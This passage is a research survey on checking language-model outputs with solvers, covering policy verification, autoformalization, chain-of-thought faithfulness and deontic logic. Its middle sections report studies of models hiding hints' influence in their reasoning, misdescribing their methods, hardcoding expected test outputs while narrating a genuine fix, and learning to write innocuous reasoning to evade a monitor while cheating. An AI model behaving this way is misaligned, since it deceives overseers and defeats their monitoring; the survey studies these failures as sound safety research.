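ARc's advantage over the language-model judges comes mostly from approving fewer answers. The judge with extended thinking approved nearly four times as many right answers, and its precision was less than two points lower, a gap too small to mean much when ARc made only ten wrong approvals. Randomly discarding that judge's approvals until only 179 remained would leave about 13 wrong ones and give it a soundness score of 99.2%, which meets the target.

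An and colleagues accept low recall for two reasons. First, their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, in industries where wrongly telling someone that they qualify for 0% interest does harm. These customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in approval of a wrong answer, which the soundness score measures. Second, the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. Accepting low recall therefore makes sense for a company with enough employees. But ARc withheld approval from 85% of the right answers, so without successful revisions the employees would get most of the questions.

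AWS makes a stronger claim to customers. In *Prove it part 2*, a post for startups, it promises that the tool "never asserts something it cannot prove". The ten wrong approvals are compatible with that promise, because each had a proof about the formulas. In *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", provided the translation is unambiguous. In the test by An and colleagues, ARc's accuracy over all decisions was 42.4%, because every correct answer it declined to approve counts as an error.

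### Revising the answers

Revision recovers some of the lost approvals. An and colleagues collected policies from six businesses and had a language model rewrite its answers using ARc's feedback. The share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds, with most of the gain coming from answers that had been satisfiable. The two scenarios show which condition is missing, so the model can change "yes" to "yes, if you have more than 12 months of service", which is also a better answer. About 69% of satisfiable answers became valid within five rounds, compared with 25% of answers with an ambiguous translation and none of the impossible answers.

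These are ARc's own verdicts, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were correct. On the test set, ten rounds raised the share ARc judged valid from 10.5% to 23.6%. The published figures imply that a panel of language-model judges rejected roughly two in five of the answers ARc had approved there. The judges may well have been wrong in many of those cases, since they also reject most correct answers.

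One result clearly favours ARc. The test set contains 14 questions that the documents don't answer, and after ten rounds of revision ARc had approved an answer to only one. Three of the four rival methods, all of which use a language model as judge, had approved an answer to all 14, and they approved more than 99% of answers overall. A chatbot that keeps revising its answers can apparently get a language-model judge to approve almost anything, but has a much harder time with a solver.

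### Where translations go wrong

If the solver works correctly and the test's labels are right, a wrong approval must come from a mistranslation of the policy or the answer.

Some translations fail because the policy has no variable for something that matters. According to AWS, a "valid" verdict covers only what the variables capture, so a claim that relies on a fake doctor's note can pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The language models use the variables' descriptions to match a customer's words to the policy, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. The translator can also cause an error by writing "eligible for parental leave" as a bare statement instead of as the conclusion of an if-then rule. AWS notes that the solver will then treat the statement as true of everyone. A customer who mentions being ineligible would therefore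 contradict the policy.

Pronouns and words about time cause errors even in the data used to measure translation. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets that pair English instructions with formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One instruction tells a robot to go first to place 1, then to place 2, and stay there. The dataset's formula allows the robot to pass through place 2 on the way to place 1, but Saha and colleagues think that a writer who includes "first" probably means to forbid this. Another instruction tells the robot not to visit place 1 before place 2 and afterwards to "remain there", without making clear which place "there" is.

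Saha and colleagues removed 48% of the entries. Some were ambiguous about time, and others had wrong or trivial formulas or didn't suit the version of temporal logic the researchers used. In one dataset, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. The researchers reworded seven other entries to fix unclear pronouns. Ordinary prompting with a few examples had translated 76.5% of one synthetic dataset correctly, but it scored 97.4% without the entries that were ambiguous about time, so much of the apparent mistranslation was a disagreement about what the English meant.

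Clean benchmarks, however, are much easier than real rules. The instructions in one of these datasets average 9 words, while the sections of Virginia's driving law average 273. Saha and colleagues generated four translations of each text, using two language models at two settings each. All four translations had the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark instructions but only 25.0% of the Virginia sections.

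Missing vocabulary was again the main weakness. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of behaviour, including speeding and following too closely. The vocabulary had only one term for aggressive driving, so the formula amounted to "never drive aggressively". That is faithful to the section in a sense, but it doesn't help a program recognize aggressive driving.

### Why two translations can agree and both be wrong

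ARc's main defence against bad translations is to compare several of them. With one translation per answer, it approved 317 answers correctly and 27 wrongly. Requiring three translations to agree reduced these to 169 and 10. Most of the drop in wrong approvals comes from approving fewer answers, but agreement also helps to identify the good translations, since discarding approvals at random until 179 remained would have left about 14 wrong ones.

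Another method is to translate the formula back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates that English into a second formula.
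4. Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, by searching for a case in which one is true and the other false.

If the formulas differ, a language model decides which translation went wrong and repairs it. Without repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Repairs raised this to between 79% and 86%, and to 91% and 95% when Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations.

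Passing this test is some evidence that a formula is faithful to the rule. One of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones to be faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. With so few formulas, the difference could be chance. A faithful formula can fail the test because of an error in step 2 or 3, which doesn't affect the formula that anyone would use. An automatic comparison of each rule with its back-translation found the two unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the passing rules and 29% of the failing ones, but Amrollahi and colleagues caution that this comparison is unreliable on legal text.

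The round trip cannot detect what the first step leaves out. Suppose the translator drops the condition about full-time work from the parental-leave rule, so the formula is "months > 12 → eligible". The back-translation reads "anyone with more than 12 months of service is eligible", which accurately describes the formula. Translating this back into logic gives the same formula, so Z3 confirms that the two are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues give a similar example and say that formulas that pass still need expert review before any safety-critical use. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also calls round-trip translation an unreliable test of whether the original translation was correct, and instead compares the back-translation with the original text clause by clause.

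ARc avoids this problem when it checks an answer, because its three language models all read the original text. If one of them drops a condition, the others will probably keep it. But they may all interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way, and they all work with the same variables. They also translate only the conversation. The policy's rules were translated earlier, and the agreement test doesn't cover that translation. If the policy model is missing the condition about full-time work, three perfect translations of a part-time employee's question will still agree, and ARc will approve the wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0.

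NEUROSTAR goes further and makes its translators resolve their disagreements. It finds sequences of events that one formula permits and another forbids, asks language models which of these fit the text, and has the translators revise their formulas. The translations converged for 107 of the 108 Virginia sections. Saha and colleagues concede that the translators sometimes converge on the same wrong formula, but accept this because it was much rarer in their tests than converging on the right one. However, each translator sees the others' formulas while revising, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between translators that worked separately.

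Human raters tested 106 Virginia formulas. For each one, they looked at one sequence of events that the formula forbids and decided whether the law forbids it too. They found that it does for 89 formulas (84%). A formula can pass this test and still be wrong in other ways, so 84% is roughly an upper limit on the share of correct formulas.

### Can people check the rules?

In principle, people can find errors that the translators share. An and colleagues tested this on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, using 62 test cases to compare an uncorrected policy model with one that people had revised. The uncorrected model approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. The revised model approved 20, all correctly, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%.

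The revision took several person-hours, much of it spent deciding what the policy meant. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but not whether this applies to those who travelled anyway. The reviewers also found rules that contradicted each other, including one about passengers who were denied boarding. An airline can settle such questions by deciding what its policy is, but a company can't do the same with an ambiguous statute it has to comply with.

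The results are encouraging, but the test was small. Only 18 cases were ones that ARc should not have approved, so even with no wrong approvals among them, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 15%. About a third of the tests were held out, so some of the others may have guided the revision. The revised model still failed to approve more than half of the right answers.

Longer policies would take far more work. From a 274-page document, ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS says the tool now automates part of the correction by diagnosing failed tests and proposing changes to the formulas, and that a person approves each change. This approval is useful only if the person understands what the change does.

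Software engineers often misjudge what a written policy allows. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested 41 graduate students and software engineers with moderate AWS experience on access-control policies, the files that determine who can open which data on a cloud server. When asked to list everything a policy gave access to, 61% succeeded. When participants compared two policies that looked different but permitted exactly the same things, only 44% recognized that the second policy added no access, and only 39% recognized that it removed none.

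The same people then repeated the tasks with PolicySummarizer, a tool that computes exactly what a policy permits and displays it as a short pattern. Their success rates rose to 100%, 95% and 93%. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice must explain some of the improvement, though Vatsa and colleagues estimate that it doesn't explain all of it.

PolicySummarizer uses a language model only to shorten the result. For one small policy, the exact pattern ran to more than 4,000 characters, and the language model reduced it to a single line. The tool then counts how many requests, up to a maximum length, match both patterns, and uses the long one if the overlap is too small. Without such a check, relying on a language model's explanation would be risky. When Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models whether a policy would allow particular requests, the models were right 59% to 68% of the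 time, where guessing would get 50%, even though they wrote fluent and consistent descriptions of the policies. The best of them was Grok 3, from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

ARc offers something similar when it generates scenarios from a policy model. A reviewer at the airline doesn't need to read formulas to decide whether a passenger who flew six hours late should get a refund. The Ryanair study didn't measure how many errors people catch this way compared with reading the rules or writing their own tests.

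## Whether a checked argument shows how the model reached its answer

All the checks described so far work on what a model has written. They can establish that the text is a valid argument, but someone who asks why the chatbot answered yes may want to know what actually made it answer yes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought cannot settle this without further tests. They list four conditions for a faithful explanation:

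1. Causal relevance: each step affects the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
2. Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning, and not from some other factor that the reasoning hides.
3. Completeness: the chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal operation.
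4. Soundness: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law. This is looser than the logician's "valid, with true premises".

Barez and colleagues say that faithfulness does not strictly require soundness, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four of their conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first position is more convincing, since an accurate report of a bad argument is still accurate. But soundness is the only one of the four that a solver can test, so logical checks would be testing a condition that faithfulness does not require.

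One of their examples, slightly changed, shows the problem. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The usual solution is to compute the third side as √(25 + 144) = 13 and add 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Suppose the prompt also mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 30 cm, and the model copies this number and then writes out the usual solution. A solver would approve every line. But the model would have answered 30 whatever steps it wrote, the answer came from the professor, and the text never mentions her. The chain is therefore a flawless proof that fails the other three conditions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already fixed.

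The solver would have been more useful if the professor had suggested a wrong answer, such as 32 cm. A valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise, so a model that justifies a wrong answer leaves a mistake in the text for a checker to find, while a model that justifies a right answer may leave none.

Some researchers reply that a good argument for a right answer is valuable whether or not the model used it. This is true for the triangle, because the proof establishes the perimeter however the model found it. But an argument for one answer is not enough for someone who has to rely on the model's next answer. The chatbot from the first section says yes whenever a question about leave contains a number above 12, so it may give an employee a wrong answer even if its previous yes was correct and provable.

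### What models leave out

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers look for any acknowledgment of this in the chain of thought.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When hints in the prompt changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

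In newer studies, the chain acknowledges the hint more often, but the rates vary a lot. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Excluding one kind that only reordered the options, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. In a smaller comparison, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

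The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which the chain acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

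Models were thus more open about hints that involved breaking rules than about deferring to an expert or to their own past answers.

These percentages depend heavily on the method of measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in 2025. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model, so it is not good evidence that models have become more honest. Classifying the same chains of thought by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

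The result of a check also depends on which text the checker receives. Many models write a long reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user, often with a short justification. Young searched the traces and the answers for keywords related to the hints and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A tool that checks only the answer sent to a customer would therefore usually miss an influence that appears in the trace.

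Models also misreport their methods without artificial hints. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A solver would confirm every step of that description, since 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Both methods give 95, and only examining the network can show which one the model used.

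Logical checks catch one kind of unfaithful reasoning. A model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm and later use 13 cm for the same side without comment. It must have corrected the mistake somewhere outside the text, and a solver would detect the contradiction between the two values.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the model's architecture causes the mismatch. A language model processes information along many paths at once, but its explanation has to be a single sequence of text, so the text describes at most some of what happened. Much of their evidence comes from small models. They also found that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the reasoning text is faithful. For medical papers the figure was 40%, though there were only 35 of them.

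### Do hint tests exaggerate the problem?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still describe part of what the model did. They call such a chain incomplete and reserve "unfaithful" for text that misrepresents the computation. They replaced the whole text of chains that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the model had not used the reasoning, its answer should have stayed the same. In many of their settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting for 60%.

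Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint, c_h the chain written with it, and p the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Averaged over the questions:

- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
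- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers give the model the question without the hint, but with the chain it wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chains did not mention the professor, but they still made the hinted answer more likely for every model and question set in the main experiment, so the text was part of the cause of that answer.

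A chain of reasoning that contributes to a model's answer should not be dismissed as decoration, but a logical check can still miss why the model chose those arguments. Suppose a professor's opinion leads the model to select arguments for answer B. The chain contributes to answer B, and each argument in it may be valid, but a reader cannot tell that the model would have argued for answer A without the professor's opinion.

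Another of Zaman and Srivastava's results is weaker than it looks. They sampled many chains for each question and computed the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For one model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, which they take as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if every question had the same rate, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of chains would also reach about 90%, because 1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89. A user normally sees only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about selecting favorable chains and answer that the chance barely rose with k for other kinds of hint, but that would happen whenever models almost never mention the hint.

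Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about how complete a model's stated reasoning should be. Someone auditing a decision would want to find an omitted factor that changed the answer.

### Which steps made a difference

Researchers can also measure the effect of a step without planting anything in the prompt. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a chain off before a given step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same after the step. The difference is what they call the step's advantage:

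advantage of a step = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step)

They call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that both look like routine self-checking. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

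Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. Only about 2% of steps in the main experiment were consequential. On their measure, random guessing scores about 0.02, and noise in the data limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Training raised the score considerably, to about 0.3, on chains that ended in wrong answers, but the score on chains that ended in right answers reached at most 0.10. The problems were all mathematical, and the models that generated the chains had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

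A solver cannot replace this measurement, because a step's logical importance can differ from its causal importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a long true-or-false expression correctly. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have worked out that part anyway.

The same example limits what one can conclude from a low advantage. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. But each of the 50 continuations contains its own reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer every time would get the same result as one that knew it in advance. The result therefore does not show that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to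 write, as Du and colleagues infer it had.

The method is more revealing when combined with a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories whose authors had behaved wrongly, according to the strong consensus of an online community. The model excused the author in 37% of cases without a hint and in 95% with a hint suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so the hint usually settled the moral verdict and the reasons written afterwards made no measurable difference.

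*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes using resampling to find where an unmentioned hint takes effect. The hint might produce one obviously illogical step, which a solver could reject, or it might slightly bias many steps without introducing a logical error into any of them.

### When the model needs its reasoning

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful when the model cannot solve the task without it, because the intermediate results that the model has to write down and use later are part of the computation. In support of this, Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easier problems contained one less often. Barez and colleagues agree, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. But they add that some models also do better when they can produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots,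 before they answer, so a model may need the extra text without needing its content.

Logical checks work best on short arguments from explicit rules, such as the one about parental leave. A capable model can answer the questions these arguments address without writing out any steps, so the arguments that are easiest to check may give the least evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models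 tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

### Adding causal tests to logical ones

If a solver can test only one of the four conditions, one solution is to test the others separately and combine the results. NSF-CoT, the method by Pramanik and colleagues that estimates which facts a model relied on, gives every step three scores:

- groundedness: whether all the facts in the context support the step
- validity: whether the facts that the model relied on support the step
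- utility: whether the step helps to reach the final answer

"Validity" here means that the model relied on the facts that justify its step, which is different from validity in logic. Suppose an employee's message says that she works 38 hours a week, has been there for 18 months and has her manager's support. The model writes that she is eligible. The hours and the months entail this under the company's rules, so the step is grounded. But suppose the step would change if the message left out the manager's support, and would stay the same if it left out the 18 months. Then the model relied on a fact that does not justify the step, and the validity score should be low, even though an ordinary logical check would approve the step.

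Pramanik and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions that come with relevant facts. They report that it consistently outperformed causal mediation analysis, tests that alter the chain, and monitoring of the model's behavior. The method is the most direct answer to the problem so far because it tests both whether an argument is good and whether the model used it.

However, the causal half is an estimate, and such estimates are difficult to make for neural networks. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that a model can reach the same conclusion by several internal routes, and that another route can take over when a researcher blocks one. So removing the 18 months might leave the step unchanged even if the model had used that fact. NSF-CoT also attributes steps only to facts in the context, so an influence from the model's training, such as a habit of agreeing with customers,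 would not appear on its list. Its logical half combines an SMT solver with a language model that judges whether one statement follows from another, so it is not purely formal.

### Letting the solver find the answer

Another approach removes the gap instead of measuring it. In Logic-LM and LINC, the language model only translates the problem into formulas, and a solver derives the answer from them. Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues, does the same with ordinary program code. All four conditions then hold within the formal part. Altering a formula that the derivation needs can change the answer, and a hint can influence the solver only through the formulas.

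The hint can still influence the formulas. Suppose an employee writes that she has been with the company for "about a year", and the rule requires more than 12 months. If she adds that someone in the personnel department has already told her she is eligible, the translator may write months = 13 where it would otherwise have written months = 12. The solver then proves that she is eligible, and this proof does cause the chatbot's answer. But the model has still rationalized the answer by choosing the premise that leads to it. The translation errors in the previous section were mostly innocent, and a check for mistakes would not distinguish them from a biased choice between two defensible readings.

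Still, this is progress, because a reader can see "months = 13" and ask where it came from, whereas a bias spread over ten paragraphs of prose is much harder to notice. Researchers could also run a hint experiment on the translator by translating the message with and without the remark about the personnel department and having a solver test whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. This comparison would not need a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, but researchers would need to repeat it, because *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites evidence that merely rephrasing a statement can change its translation.

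That work also covers the last step, in which a language model turns the solver's verdict back into words. The model can report something different from what the solver found, especially if someone has planted instructions in its input. The researchers measured this mismatch and built a mechanism that eliminates it. This step is easier to secure than the translation of the question, because software can compare the report with a known verdict, while the translation has no such reference.

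Methods that use a solver can also be less accurate and apply to fewer questions. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), models that reasoned in ordinary text were more accurate than solver-based methods, even though the problems were purely logical. Young points out that Faithful CoT does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols. Many of the questions people most want explained are of this kind, such as why a model recommended one applicant over another.

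### Proving facts about the network

A proof about the network itself would not depend on the model's account of its reasoning. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues produced such proofs for very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute. The researchers trained the networks to output the largest of several numbers, then proved that the networks' accuracy could not be lower than a certain value.

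One can always prove this by running the network on every possible input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, which requires a correct account of how the network works. For example, if one can show that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, one need not try every combination of the smaller ones. If the account is wrong, the proof fails or guarantees only a low accuracy. Such a proof therefore tests the explanation against the network's actual computation, which a solver that receives only text cannot do.

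However, real networks follow such accounts only approximately. A proof has to allow for the worst case at every approximation, and these allowances add up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. The networks in these experiments also did a single, precisely defined task. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a good answer to an employee's question, so it would be unclear what to prove even with a full understanding of the network.

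For larger models, researchers use internal information to detect unfaithful reasoning rather than to prove that reasoning is faithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to recognize when a hint was driving the answer. The probes did better than monitors that read the text when applied after the model had finished its reasoning, and about as well when applied before it had written any. The earlier result suggests that the network's internal activity often reflected the hint's influence before the written reasoning began.

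*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that follows how a network's internal activity develops over the whole chain. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74 on five sets of examples, where guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen3, one of the two models tested, it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.58 for a language model that judged only the text. The network's internal activity therefore contains information that the text lacks, but the detector is wrong about a quarter of the time, so its results do not amount to proof. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* also warns that such probes can perform worse on material unlike their training data.

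### What happens when models are trained to pass

Developers can reward models for reasoning that a checker approves, as Feng and colleagues did when they used VeriCoT's verdicts in training. This makes valid arguments more likely. But because the reward depends on the text, an argument that the model used to reach its answer gets the same reward as an equally valid one that it did not use.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related kind of reward in 2025. Their models had learned to cheat on tasks, and a monitor could often detect this because the models discussed it in their reasoning. When the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and went on cheating. That monitor was a language model looking for signs of misbehavior. A solver that checks for invalid steps is less likely to accept an invalid argument, but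 a model can still pass the check with a valid argument that is unrelated to how it reached its answer.

Rewarding only the final answer is not safe either. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases, according to Young. Jia and colleagues describe a similar danger in programming, where a model is rewarded if its repair of faulty code passes a few visible tests. The model can write a table of the expected outputs for just those tests, while its chain of thought describes a careful search for the fault. Each statement about the fault might be correct, so a logical check of the chain would find nothing wrong.

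Jia and colleagues change how the model learns without changing the reward. Information can get from the prompt to the answer through the chain of thought or by bypassing it, and they try to weaken the bypass. In one version, the part of the network that produces the answer cannot attend directly to the prompt while training adjusts the network, so the model learns to draw on its written reasoning. In tests on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, the interventions generally made the answers depend more on the chain and made shortcuts more visible in it. In some settings, the models also became less susceptible to wrong hints.

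Unlike rewards for valid text, this approach addresses the causal conditions directly. But the models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Even with the direct path blocked, a model's internal activity at each word of the chain carries information from the prompt, and the answer can draw on that information without it appearing in readable words. Success is also hard to measure. One of the researchers' measures of whether the answer needs the chain ranked two models in the opposite order from the hint test, so they stopped relying on that measure alone.

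How much training pressure matters depends partly on how well models can control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control, and called this reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggled to do this over very long texts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would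 affect it. One such decision is whether to use a solver's approval as a training reward. A developer who does so would need a separate causal test, kept out of the reward, to tell whether the reasoning had become more faithful or only more valid.

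## Writing ethical norms as rules a machine can check

The rules in the parental-leave example define who is eligible, but they don't include any obligations. A checker meant to keep a system within ethical limits also needs norms, such as "the company ought to grant leave to an eligible employee". Norms are awkward to formalize because people and machines can break them. If the norm is written as the ordinary formula "eligible → granted" and the company refuses an eligible employee, the formula contradicts the facts, and a solver can't distinguish a broken norm from an error in the data.

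Deontic logic avoids this with an operator O, read as "it ought to be the case that". The formulas O(granted) and ¬granted are consistent, and together they describe a violation. A checker still needs definitions alongside its norms. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that prohibits violations of patient privacy. The prohibition does not affect a program that opens a certain file until another rule states that opening this file counts as a privacy violation.

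### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, defines prohibition and permission in terms of obligation:

- p is forbidden: F(p) = O(¬p)
- p is permitted: P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

To classical logic it adds a rule and two axioms:

- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then O(p).
- Distribution: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)).
- No conflict: O(p) → ¬O(¬p).

O(p) can be read as the claim that p is true in every ideal world, meaning a world where everyone does what they should. The no-conflict axiom then amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists. If O(p) and O(¬p) both held, p would have to be both true and false in that world.

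In standard deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden." Written rules often use a stronger kind of permission that makes an exception to a prohibition, as when traffic law lets ambulances pass a red light. Standard deontic logic cannot express this kind of permission, because "forbidden" and "permitted" contradict each other by definition.

### Proving that an action is permitted

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. The premises of the proof are an ethical code that people have chosen and formalized, general facts about matters such as time and action, and facts about the particular place, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot waits while people decide.

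Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive-care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Standard deontic logic does not say whose obligation something is, so Bringsjord and colleagues use a logic that can express "this robot ought to see to it that p". They then ask which of four codes guarantees that both patients get proper care:

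| What the code requires | Does it guarantee proper care for both? |
|---|---|
| Robot 1 must end life support | no |
| Robot 1 must end life support, and Robot 2 must delay the painkiller | no |
| Robot 2 must not delay the painkiller | no |
| Robot 2 must not delay the painkiller, and Robot 1 must not end life support | yes |

The result is unsurprising, since the successful code names the two wrongs and forbids both. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their strict obligations, but whether a real robot would do so is much of what one would want to know. Comparing codes this way would be more useful for a code with hundreds of rules, whose combined consequences nobody can see at a glance. However, Bringsjord and colleagues say that their approach is powerless where people cannot write such a code, and they advise against using robots for life-or-death tasks in those cases.

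Requiring a proof of permission also causes problems when the code doesn't cover an action, because the premises then entail neither that the action is permitted nor that it is forbidden. A robot that needs a proof of permission won't act, even when the action would be useful, while a robot that stops only for a proof of prohibition will go ahead even when the action is dangerous.

### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

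Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a program for unmanned aircraft that handles such cases by ranking norms according to how bad it is to break them. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A planner suggests three routes and lists what each one puts at risk, with higher numbers for graver violations:

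| Route | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | the aircraft itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | an aircraft with people on board (4) |

The program compares each plan's most serious violation first, so it turns left. If those are equally serious, it compares the less serious ones. For example, when the aircraft runs low on fuel, landing on an empty road and landing in a field with power lines both risk damage to critical infrastructure. Landing in the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the program chooses the road.

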